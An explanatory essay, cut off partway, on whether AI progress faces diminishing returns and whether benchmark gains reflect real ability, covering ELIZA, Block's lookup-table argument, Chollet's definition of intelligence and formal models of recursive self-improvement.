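# Diminishing Returns in Machine Improvement, and Whether Machines Can Seem Smarter Without Becoming Smarter

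## The two claims, and what would count as a real gain

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve in generations. A developer trains a system, releases it, and replaces it with a better one some months later. One of the main disputes about AI is how long and how fast this can continue. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described the extreme possibility, an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design better machines, which then design still better ones. Sceptics of fast progress make two claims in reply, which people often confuse. One is that each generation is a smaller improvement than the last. The other is that machines can look more intelligent while gaining little real ability.

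Either claim can be true without the other. If each new system is better at unfamiliar problems, but by a smaller margin every time, progress is real but slowing. If developers train each new system on more and more material resembling the published tests, scores might rise as fast as ever, or faster, while the systems get no better at anything else. The progress would then be an illusion, even though it showed no sign of slowing.

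Anyone who makes both claims has a problem with evidence. If test scores do not track ability, then flattening scores do not show that ability has stopped growing. Developers may only have run out of easy ways to raise scores. Any argument that progress is or is not slowing therefore has to rest on measures that track ability rather than the appearance of it.

### What diminishing returns are

Most of the systems in dispute are language models, which are programs with billions of numbers that training adjusts to make the program better at predicting the next piece of a text. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. *Loss* is the model's average error in predicting text, so lower is better. Researchers sometimes convert loss to another scale, called *perplexity*. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as unsure of the next piece, on average, as if it had to pick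 among four equally likely ones. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. *Algorithmic efficiency* rises when a better method reaches the same level of ability with less training compute; if half the compute is enough, efficiency has doubled. A *model generation* is one system and the successor that replaces it.

*Returns* are the output gained from added input, so the word means little until one names both the input and the unit of output. Suppose each generation of a model family uses ten times the compute of the one before and scores ten points higher on some benchmark. Returns per generation are constant, but returns per unit of compute shrink roughly tenfold each time. "Each generation improves by less" and "each improvement takes more input" are therefore different complaints. The second can hold for years without the first, as long as somebody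 keeps paying for the growing input or finds methods that make better use of it.

Returns diminish when each equal addition of input yields less output than the one before. Economists such as Turgot and Ricardo developed the idea for farmland. Total output may or may not have a limit when returns diminish, as two imaginary farms show. On both, the first kilogram of seed yields a ton of grain and the second yields half a ton. On one farm, each further kilogram yields half as much as the one before, so the total never reaches two tons, however much seed the farmer sows. On the other, the third kilogram yields a third of a ton, the fourth a quarter, and the fifth a fifth. The total there grows without limit, passing 7 tons by the thousandth kilogram and 14 tons by the millionth, and each tenfold increase in seed adds about 2.3 tons.

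The two farms have identical output for the first two kilograms, so shrinking gains alone do not show whether there is a ceiling. Someone who has seen only the early part of a curve needs other evidence. Scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate a model's loss to compute, model size or data, also describe shrinking gains. Output still rises under diminishing returns, as it does on both farms with every kilogram. Economists use a separate term, negative returns, for when more input reduces output, as when a factory floor is so crowded that one more worker gets in everybody's way.

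### Looking intelligent

The doubt about appearances is older than language models. In *What Computers Can't Do* and later essays, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1972) argued that AI researchers of his day mistook their early successes for the first steps on a continuous path to AI. He called this the first-step fallacy, a term borrowed from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes his description of the fallacy, in which researchers have been on this path since their first programs, so "any improvement in our programs no matter how trivial counts as progress". Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

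The monkey's gain in height is real, but the observer is wrong to count it as progress towards the moon, because even a taller tree would not get the monkey there. The first-step fallacy therefore differs from both of the sceptics' claims. It is a mistake about what the gains lead to, and it would still be a mistake if the gains were large and growing.

AI researchers criticized Dreyfus as sharply as he had criticized them. Papert (1968) answered him in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) memo subtitled "A Budget of Fallacies". The best reply, though, is that a first step may still lead somewhere even if it does not guarantee the last. Mitchell lists IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as systems that somebody hailed as a step towards something general. Deep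 Blue's method of searching through chess moves led to no general system, while GPT-3's method became the basis of the general-purpose models that followed it. Nobody could have told from the announcements which method would lead further. Dreyfus expected common sense to be the obstacle that stopped progress, and Mitchell agreed in mid-2021. That was a forecast about machines, so it should be judged by how later machines turned out. The warning that a first step does not guarantee the last is a point of logic, and it holds whether or not the forecast was right.

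A program can seem intelligent to people while having almost no intelligence. *ELIZA* (1966), by the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, describes a conversation program that takes the user's sentence apart by rules tied to key words and builds a reply by other rules. Its best-known version imitates a psychiatrist. The philosopher Ned Block explains how simple the program is in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). It ranks "father" above "everybody" as a key word, so if a user says their father is afraid of everybody, it replies with a stock question about fathers. It turns "you" into "I" and "me" into "you". It stores sentences containing "my" and brings one back when a later remark has no key word. If that fails too, it uses a list of evasive replies. All this takes only two hundred lines of code, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the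 program in private.

The *ELIZA effect* is this tendency to read understanding or feeling into the output of a simple program. ELIZA's role as a psychiatrist contributed much to the effect. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) quotes Weizenbaum's later explanation that when a psychiatrist asks to hear about San Francisco's fishing fleet, nobody wonders why he knows nothing about it. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967), Weizenbaum observed that a puzzling reply can even raise the listener's opinion of their conversation partner, because the listener invents a deeper meaning to make sense of it. If the listener has to make too many excuses for the partner and they begin to contradict one another, the listener's whole image of the partner may collapse.

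That collapse limits how much the ELIZA effect can explain. The illusion needs a cooperative user. Block concedes that the program seldom fools anyone who sets out to explore its capacities for long, and a charitable reading doesn't raise a score on an exam. People also sometimes mistake humans for machines. At the 2003 Loebner Prize, a contest in which judges chat with both people and programs, each of the two human participants struck at least one judge as a machine. The ELIZA effect is a good reason to distrust all impressions of intelligence, but it doesn't establish whether any particular machine is intelligent.

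Researchers build benchmarks partly to replace impressions with numbers, but a benchmark's name can mislead people about what its scores mean. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott used the phrase "wishful mnemonic" in criticizing programmers who named a routine UNDERSTAND. They could have called it G0034, he argued, and then tried to persuade somebody that it understood anything. Mitchell applies the phrase to tests. By 2021 machines had outscored people on the General Language Understanding Evaluation, and headlines reported that a machine had beaten humans at understanding language. But the test covered only a narrow part of general language understanding. Models could also reach right answers by *shortcuts*, statistical regularities that go along with the right answer in the data but not elsewhere.

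### Block's machine and its size

ELIZA breaks down under questioning, but Block wanted to know whether a machine could withstand any line of questioning and still have no intelligence. He was criticizing the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and with a person, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which.

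Block's machine is a lookup table, a store of ready answers. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) gives the example of multiplication tables, which let children retrieve the product of seven and eight without working it out. Block's machine does the same with conversation. If the test lasts an hour, the number of possible conversations is finite, though enormous, because English has a finite number of words and a person can type only so many in an hour. A very large team of programmers goes through them all and keeps each one in which one party's contributions make sense, perhaps by working out what an imaginary Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the judge types again, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three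 sentences so far, and so on until the hour is up. Every reply is sensible, whatever the judge types. Yet Block writes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", since a programmer thought up any clever pun it prints.

Block concludes that behaviour alone cannot make a system intelligent and that the way the system produces the behaviour matters too. Many philosophers object that "intelligent" just means performing sensibly across every new situation, and that Block has changed the subject by looking inside. Michael Dummett, whom Block quotes, held something close to this view about knowledge of a language. Block answers with an example in which Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once and passes each one's moves to the other. Jones's brilliant play is no evidence of his own intelligence, so the ordinary concept of intelligence already allows for performances that merely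 echo somebody else's. Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that Block's machine lacks intelligence, but argues that this is because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings.

The more useful reply for anyone judging real machines concerns size. Block himself puts the number of conversations for an hour's test at around 10^1500, more than there are particles in the universe. This does not trouble him, because he is making a point about a concept and needs only a machine that is logically possible. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, worked out how long a test such a machine could pass if it had to obey physics. Speech carries about 16.7 bits of information a second (200 words a minute at 5 bits a word), so there are about 2^(16.7*t*) possible conversations lasting *t* seconds. A store of radius *r* that packs in information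 at density *α* holds about *αr*³ bits. Setting the two equal gives the longest test the machine can pass:

*t* = log₂(*αr*³) / 16.7

Shieber first assumes a store the size of the universe with one bit in every Planck volume, a space far smaller than any atom. The machine could then last at most 37 seconds, or about 27 once we allow for the time signals take to cross the store. With a more realistic terabit per cubic centimetre and a store one mile in radius, it lasts less than 6 seconds. The formula is an extreme case of diminishing returns, because *t* grows only with the logarithm of the storage. A universe ten times older, with a thousand times the volume, would add 0.6 seconds.

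No such table can exist, then, for a conversation of ordinary length. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) describes how other writers used this point in a related debate. They argued that a program that passed would have to be compact, and that we could explain its success only by supposing that it contains representations of abstract concepts and capacities for learning and reasoning. Aaronson finds the argument interesting but declines to say whether it settles anything about consciousness. Block replies that a critic who appeals to compactness has started to care about how the machine works, which is what he wanted to establish. We can accept Block's point and still draw the practical conclusion that a machine of limited size which does well across a wide enough range of new situations cannot be doing it by recall alone.

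A benchmark, however, covers a narrow range of situations. The answer key to 500 four-option questions takes up 1,000 bits, about a line or two of text. So although Block's machine could not physically be built to hold an hour's conversation, one could be built to pass a published exam. The realistic version is a model whose training data included the questions. Partial versions are also possible. Block suggested that a modest store of conversations, combined with ELIZA's tricks, might do as well in a Turing test as most people would.

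### Chollet's definition

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) focuses on what a machine needed to acquire its skills rather than on what it can do. He argues that skill is a poor sign of intelligence in a machine because developers can "buy" as much of it as they like by building in knowledge or adding training data. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have acquired the skill through some general capacity to learn, but a chess program need not have. Chollet uses this to answer an old complaint, recorded by the historian Pamela McCorduck, that each time a machine masters something, critics move the goalposts and declare that it was never thinking. In his view the critics are partly right, because the intelligence belongs to the engineers who wrote the program.

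Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency at acquiring skill over some scope of tasks, accounting for priors (what the system knew at the start), experience (how much practice it had) and generalisation difficulty (how far the tasks lie from that practice). By this definition, if two systems with similar priors get the same amount of practice on tasks they weren't told about in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. His formal version separates the system that learns from the fixed "skill program" it produces. He built a benchmark of abstract puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, to measure the system that learns. This distinction makes the sceptics' second claim precise. A new model that scores higher because its developer trained it on ten times as much data has more skill, but not necessarily more intelligence.

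Chollet does not present this as the only valid definition, and it has a serious rival. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter condensed some 70 definitions into an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their standard counts a machine's skills in a thousand fields regardless of how it acquired them. An employer, or an official worried about misuse, has good reason to prefer this standard. Chollet accepts that performance on a task is the right measure when the only aim is to do that task as first specified.

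His own standard is also awkward to apply, because it requires deciding what counts as experience. Mitchell quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who held that the sensory and motor regions of the human brain encode a billion years of experience. Whether a person learns a new game from very few examples depends on whether those years count. In practice, the two definitions lead to overlapping evidence, because under both the most informative cases are tasks that nobody prepared the machine for.

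### Five marks of a real gain

A gain is real if it carries over to new tasks, changed conditions or useful results. Five observable signs help distinguish real gains from apparent ones, though each has problems.

*Success on unseen items* is the most basic. Memorised answers don't help once the questions change, so a rise in scores on questions written after training ended counts for more than an equal rise on old ones. But a new question may closely follow the pattern of many older ones, and a developer who trains heavily on that pattern can raise the score without broadening the ability much.

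Testing for *stability under small changes* exposes shortcuts. If someone renames the people in a word problem, changes the numbers or reorders the answer options, a solver that understands the problem should do almost as well. Mitchell describes changes too small for people to perceive that still cause deep-learning systems to make errors. The test needs a human baseline, because small changes can also hurt people's performance. Chollet cites experiments on the travelling salesman problem, the task of finding the shortest route through a set of points. People solve small cases almost perfectly by eye, but when asked for the longest route instead, they did worse than one of the simplest mechanical rules.

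*Learning from fewer examples* comes directly from Chollet's definition. If a model learns an unfamiliar task from five examples when its predecessor needed fifty, a larger store of answers to old questions will not explain the difference. But wider experience might, because the newer model has usually seen far more data and the task may be less unfamiliar to it than the experimenter thinks.

*Results nobody had before* are the hardest to fake. Block's machine can print only what its programmers put in, so a table of human answers could not contain a correct proof or working algorithm that no person had produced. New results come most readily in fields where a computer or an expert can check them, and a system may find one by trying vast numbers of candidates, much as a chess program finds a move. Such a result is a real gain in its field but weak evidence of gains in others. The people who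 chose the problem and steered the search may also deserve part of the credit.

*Effects outside tests* include finished work, hours saved and money earned. Chollet points to Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning contests, where the winning models are often fitted so closely to the contest that nobody can use them on the real problem. A gain that carries over to real use is worth more than any score, and a well-measured effect is strong evidence of a real gain. But these effects arrive late and depend on prices, regulation and the habits of potential users, so their absence in the first year after a release is only weak evidence against a real gain.

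## Theory: when shrinking gains stop self-improvement

I. J. Good argued for an intelligence explosion in a few sentences of a long essay, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, written in 1965 and published in 1966. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

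Good's conclusion needs a premise he did not state about how much better each successor is and how long it takes to build. A machine that can design a better one starts a chain, but whether the chain explodes depends on those two quantities, and Good's critics and defenders have mostly argued about them.

### Shrinking gains with and without a ceiling

Suppose each machine designs the next, and the gains in ability are 50%, 25%, 12.5% and so on, halving each time. Each successor is better than its designer, but ability is only 2.38 times its starting level after ten generations and never reaches 2.4 times. Now suppose the gains are 50%, 25%, 16.7%, 12.5% and so on, with the *n*th gain equal to 50% divided by *n*. These gains also shrink, and the hundredth is only 0.5%. But ability reaches 3.7 times its starting level after ten generations, about 11 times after 100 and about 113 times after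 10,000, and it continues to grow without limit.

The two cases differ because the percentages add up to a finite total, 100%, in the first, whereas their sum grows without limit in the second. As with the two imaginary farms, the early results are similar. After three generations, the two lines of machines are at 2.11 and 2.19 times the starting level.

Even without a ceiling, progress can be very slow. In the second case, doubling ability takes four times as many generations, so if each generation takes a year, going from 11 times to 22 times takes about three centuries. A sceptic who says that self-improvement will stall may therefore mean either that ability has a limit or only that further gains will come too slowly to matter.

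### Reasons to expect smaller gains

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen argued that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder, an effect he called the "complexity brake". His 2011 article in MIT Technology Review answered the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted a "singularity", a transformation of human life by superhuman AI, by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarizes his argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that the software must come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from some way of duplicating brains, or from building an equivalent from scratch. Allen thought the detailed understanding unlikely by 2045 without a massive acceleration of science, and he expected the complexity brake to slow progress instead.

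Developers have since built language models without such an understanding of the brain, so any slowdown in brain science did not hold them back. But research on language models could slow down in a similar way.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the Vanderbilt philosopher Thorstad makes the general case by comparing research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easy fish go first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it yielded fewer than one. Replacing human researchers with machines would not solve this, because the difficulty lies in the problems that remain. Thorstad is arguing against the strong claim that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate through several orders of magnitude. He allows that shrinking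 returns may pose little threat to research that goes only modestly beyond current knowledge.

In a passage that Gwern quotes, the writer Ramez Naam argued that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design only a machine 70% as intelligent as itself. The figure is 70% because the square root of 2 is about 1.4, which is 70% of 2. But this assumes that a designer of intelligence 1 can build only a machine of intelligence 1, and in Naam's example a team of intelligence 1 built a machine of intelligence 2. If we adjust the scale to fit that success, the AI's first successor is 41% more intelligent than the AI, the next gain is 19%, and intelligence levels off at four times the team's.

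Even that ceiling depends on each machine starting its design work from scratch. If each machine builds on earlier work, the same square law gives steady growth with no ceiling, because a machine twice as intelligent faces steps that are twice as hard but works on them twice as fast.

### The argument from chess

Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, based his doubt on the Elo ratings of chess programs, which he discussed in a January 2018 post on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. A player rated 100 points above another should win 64% of the time. Over more than 30 years, computing power grew exponentially and the algorithms improved at a similar pace, but the ratings rose in a nearly straight line.

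Felten asks what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess, so that exponential growth in a machine's intelligence brought only linear growth in its performance as a designer. Intelligence would then grow at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, reaching about *T* log *T* after a time *T*. This is barely faster than linear growth. Between *T* = 100 and *T* = 1,000, intelligence would rise 15-fold, compared with tenfold for linear growth.

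The weak point in Felten's argument is its use of Elo ratings to measure improvement. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, on which the ratio between two players gives the odds that one beats the other. On that measure, chess programs improved exponentially over the same decades. Neither scale measures how good a machine of a given strength would be at designing its successor, which is what Felten's argument depends on. Felten finds it very plausible that machine design resembles chess, but writes that we can't know for sure. His post does show that Good was not justified in writing "unquestionably".

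Thorstad extends the argument to Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, where exponential growth in computing power has also come with roughly linear gains. He adds that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and that few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent as a result. This is a good argument against inferring intelligence from hardware, but it is weaker evidence about what a better researcher could do with existing hardware.

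### Bottlenecks

François Chollet, whose definition of intelligence stresses efficient learning, disputed Good's conclusion in a 2017 essay called *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, so nobody can raise it indefinitely by improving the brain alone. If one part of a system improves itself, other parts become bottlenecks. His main example was science, which builds better tools for doing science and yet, in his view, advances at a steady pace, with physics making about as much progress between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. His earlier essay *The Singularity is not coming* stresses that the pace stayed steady even though the number of scientists grew exponentially.

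Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of the explosion hypothesis, answered Chollet almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Chollet had claimed that no complex real system grows by a constant factor in each period, and Yudkowsky replied that the world economy has. The example is weaker than he suggests, because population and capital grew along with technology, whereas the dispute is about a system that improves without more outside inputs. Yudkowsky largely accepted that recent scientific progress has been linear, but blamed human institutions. Neither writer offers a unit for comparing progress in physics between two half-centuries.

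Yudkowsky's better reply is that a bottleneck can remove most of a speed-up and still leave a very large one. He imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster, with access to computers but no new physics or biology experiments. He guesses that progress might be 50 times faster rather than a thousand, because the experiments would still take time. The number is invented, but the logic is sound.

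Thorstad quantifies this limit. If nine-tenths of a process can become arbitrarily fast and the last tenth cannot speed up at all, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. It cannot accelerate endlessly while the last tenth stays slow, but it can still improve, and a tenfold speed-up is large. Ord observes that AI research running at ten times its human pace would fit a decade of progress into each year.

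Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, makes a more recent version of the sceptical case in *Lossy self-improvement*, published in his newsletter Interconnects in 2026. He accepts that AI systems already help to build their successors, but doubts that they can do this without people, that each model will bring a bigger improvement than the last, and that nothing is lost along the way. He argues that agents are good at reducing a single number, such as a model's loss, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. Copies of the same model also tend to propose the same solutions. A researcher may gain a lot from three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks for them every day. Company leaders will still decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of computing power. Lambert therefore expects progress to look more linear than exponential in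 hindsight.

Lambert had made much of this case in April 2025, in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, against a forecast called *AI 2027* in which AI eventually speeds up AI research a hundredfold or more. One commenter, who thinks a rapid explosion is likely, replied that these frictions apply to AI that automates only the coding. In the forecast, the largest speed-ups come only once AI beats people at the whole job of AI research, including the messy parts. If such AI exists, the shortage of people who can direct it no longer limits progress, though duplicated work and scarce computing power still might. Lambert and the commenter disagree mainly about how soon machines can take over the messy parts.

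### Reasons to expect sustained gains

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers supplied the premise missing from Good's argument. His *proportionality thesis* holds that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. A machine 10% more intelligent than its designer could then produce a successor at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and the gains would never shrink. Chalmers supports the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggests that the difference in their design abilities was fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important.

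Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when easy ideas were still plentiful. It also conflates intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Both objections are fair, but they show only that the thesis is unsupported, not that it is false.

In his 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky uses evidence from evolution to study returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning what a mind gains by using its abilities to improve itself. According to MIRI's summary, he argues that natural selection should stop enlarging brains once the drawbacks of a little more brain outweigh the benefit. Because human ancestors' brains kept growing for several million years, he infers that the benefit of additional brain was rising over that time,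 presumably because the brain's "software" was improving and could make better use of it.

If he is right, returns to one input can rise when another improves alongside it, so returns need not always fall. But evolution selects for surviving offspring, and a larger brain may have been an advantage because rivals also had larger brains. The evidence therefore doesn't show how quickly a mind could improve its own design. It is more useful for checking whether an argument against superhuman machines proves too much. Yudkowsky asks why such an argument would not also have ruled out humans being far more capable than chimpanzees. Chollet's point that every mind depends on its environment fails this test, because it is as true of chimpanzees as of people.

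Yudkowsky's other favourite example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with no human games and surpassed all human knowledge of Go after three days of playing against itself. It shows that a machine can surpass a civilisation's accumulated work in one field. Interconnects argues that the example is limited because such programs trained in an environment where the game was the entire world. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, whereas much of AI research has no such clear measure of success.

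### One equation for the whole dispute

Most of these arguments fit into a model of research that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995. In the notation that Ord uses, it is

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here *A* is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it rises, *L* is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for their productivity. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. At λ = 0.6, it raises the speed by only 52%, because researchers get in each other's way or make the same discoveries. Lambert's identical agents are an argument for a low λ. The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. At β = 0, a fixed number of researchers raises technology by the same percentage every year. At β = 0.9, each doubling of technology cuts that percentage by 46%. Allen's brake and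 Thorstad's pond are arguments for a high β.

With a fixed number of human researchers and a positive β, percentage growth slows down for ever. AI changes this by supplying the researchers. Let *A* now stand for the efficiency of AI, meaning how much research work it does with a given amount of computing power, and let *C* be the computing power available. The research labour is then L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

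dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If *C* stays fixed, everything in front of *A* is a constant, *k*, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = k × A^r, where r = 1 + λ − β

The *feedback exponent*, *r*, measures how strongly current ability feeds into its own growth. It exceeds 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, meaning that the additional AI labour more than makes up for the harder problems. If λ is 0.6, *r* is 0.7 when β is 0.9 and 1.2 when β is 0.4.

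The equation implies that each doubling of *A* takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. The table shows how long ten doublings, a gain of about a thousandfold, would take if the first took a year.

| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 4 times as long | about 350,000 years |
| 0 | 2 times as long | 1,023 years |
| 0.7 | 1.23 times as long | 30 years |
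| 1 | equally long | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times as long | 5.8 years |

When *r* is 1, growth is exponential. When *r* is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls over time. When *r* is above 1, the rate rises and the acceleration sustains itself. At *r* = 1.2, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into 7.7 years. Mathematicians call the end of that period a *singularity*, a narrower use of the word than Kurzweil's.

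No value of *r* produces a ceiling. Even at *r* = −1, which corresponds to the series of gains of 50% divided by *n*, ability grows without limit, though the table shows that it does so very slowly. The equation therefore supports the claim that self-improvement slows down if *r* is below 1, but a hard stop has to come from something the equation leaves out. Growth can also be fast even as returns diminish. At *r* = 0.7, returns diminish throughout, yet efficiency rises a thousandfold in three decades.

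The equation also shows how much some forecasts assume. Linear growth in *A* requires an *r* of 0, so β has to exceed λ by 1, a much stronger condition than there simply being some friction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 model is at the other extreme. In it, the rate of improvement equals the design effort applied divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of making a further gain. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence and difficulty stays constant, *r* is 1. To get an explosion, Bostrom lets difficulty fall as intelligence rises, which makes *r* equal to 2 and sends intelligence to infinity in 18 months. He based the falling difficulty on Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Thorstad replies that chipmakers kept those doublings going only by greatly increasing their research effort, which suggests that difficulty was rising.

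### Efficiency, intelligence and time

The equation describes something narrower than Good had in mind. Because *A* is efficiency, a rise in *A* means more AI research labour from the same chips, and Ord calls the result a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. He suggests treating this as a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But efficiency might rise sharply while some abilities don't improve. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers a program can check, and it isn't clear that unlimited computing power would bring success on other tasks.

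Ord also shows that growth can stay faster than exponential for ever without reaching a singularity. If *A* grows at the rate A × log A, its percentage growth rate keeps rising and *A* overtakes any exponential, but neither becomes infinite at any date. For example, growth of 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third could continue in the same pattern without a singularity. In the equation with *r*, however, all growth that is faster than exponential ends in a singularity, so people often wrongly infer that ruling out a singularity also rules out faster-than-exponential growth. Felten makes this inference in his post when he argues that growth cannot be faster than exponential because the growth rate cannot become infinite.

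This middle case looks like a mathematical curiosity as long as improvement is continuous. In reality, an AI system has to be designed, trained and put to work before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the *generation time*. If there is a minimum generation time, whether a month or a second, only finitely many generations fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, so a singularity is impossible, however large the gains. A singularity requires generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period, and the total gains to be unlimited.

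The size of each gain matters little for this result. If every generation took half as long as the one before, even the slow series of 50% divided by *n* would reach infinity in finite time. In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example that also depends on each step taking half as long as the last. If AIs took over the research behind Moore's law, each doubling of computing speed would make them twice as fast. If the first doubling took two years, the second would take one year, the third six months, and the whole infinite series would be over in four years.

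Nobody expects this to happen literally, because chip factories take time to build and training runs take time to finish. Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. He considers it plausible that growth would first speed up as AI shortens the loop, then settle into a fast exponential once the loop can get no shorter, and later flatten as ability nears some limit.

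### When one gain produces the next

Even a real feedback loop can die out. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* gives the example of a firm that spends $10 million a year making widgets. The firm invests $5 million in research and becomes 3% more efficient, which saves $300,000 a year. At that rate the investment takes more than 16 years to pay for itself, and the savings cannot fund accelerating research.

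Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, turns this idea into a number resembling the reproduction number of an epidemic, which counts how many people each patient infects. His version is

R = χ × a / σ

Here *a* is the boost that a small improvement in AI gives to later research, χ (chi) is the share of that boost that survives testing, integration and training to reach the next system, and σ (sigma) is the rate at which further progress gets harder. If *R* is above 1, a small gain grows from one development cycle to the next, and if it is below 1, the gain fades. Burtsev measures ability on a logarithmic scale, so Jones's exponents can be used without conversion. If none of the boost is lost (χ = 1), *a* is λ, σ is β, and *R* is above 1 exactly when *r* is. The two earlier examples, with *r* values of 0.7 and 1.2, have *R* values of about 0.67 and 1.5.

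The speed of progress alone does not show whether a system's *R* is above or below 1. In Burtsev's basic model, a larger budget makes research faster without changing *R*, so progress can be rapid even when *R* is below 1. A system whose *R* has just risen above 1 may look quite ordinary. The delay between making an improvement and benefiting from it in a successor also limits the rate of amplification, however fast the research becomes. With an *R* of 1.5 and a delay of six months, a small lead can double no faster than about every ten months. Several laboratories, each with an *R* below 1, can have a combined *R* above 1 if they learn enough from one another.

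Burtsev's model includes a ceiling, which the simpler equation lacks. As a system nears the limit of a given research approach, σ rises without bound and *R* drops below 1. Self-amplification is therefore temporary, though a new approach could restart it.

Burtsev's simulations show how much can happen before self-improvement stops. Without feedback, AI reaches a level labelled artificial general intelligence after 24 years and one labelled superintelligence 72 years later. A weak feedback that never takes *R* above 1 brings the first date forward by about 3 years and the second by about 22. The strongest feedback he tries cuts the interval between them from 72 years to less than six months, with the same ceiling in place. These figures are not forecasts, because no direct estimates exist for the strength of the feedback or the rate of hardening, and Burtsev chose both to illustrate different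 outcomes.

### What has to be measured

The outcome depends on λ and β, whose values theory cannot supply. Good's argument allows for an explosion, steady growth or a plateau, depending on these values, which he did not have. Researchers have since tried to estimate *r* from records of research effort and results, but small errors matter a great deal near the critical value. If the first doubling takes a year, the first thousandfold gain takes 14 years with an *r* of 0.9 and seven and a half with an *r* of 1.1. The next thousandfold gain takes another 28 years in the first case and less than four in the second.

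Even an accurate estimate would describe only the range over which it was measured. Thorstad used this point against Chalmers's example of Turing, but it applies equally to sceptics who project today's shrinking returns into the future. Ord shows that whether growth ends in a singularity depends on the whole course of the curve, because strong returns in one stretch can make up for weak returns in another. He treats a measured exponent as limited evidence and recommends also tracking whether it is changing and how far generation times can fall. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* proposes comparing the pace of improvement with the growth in research spending. If ability rises steadily only because spending rises exponentially, the loop is not yet sustaining itself.

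## Training experiments: what more computing power buys

The simplest way to measure returns in AI is to train many models by the same recipe and change only one input, so that any improvement must come from that input. The recipe is everything else, such as the network's design, the kind of text and the training settings. When the input is computing power, these experiments quantify the sceptics' claim that gains shrink. They cannot measure the feedback exponent *r*, because *r* depends on how readily researchers find better recipes, and the recipe here is fixed.

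### Straight lines on a logarithmic graph

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) ran the best-known early experiment, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They collected the text of 20 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to, about 23 billion *tokens* (the words and pieces of words that a language model reads). They trained models ranging from 768 *parameters* (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, and measured each model's loss on text it had not been trained on.

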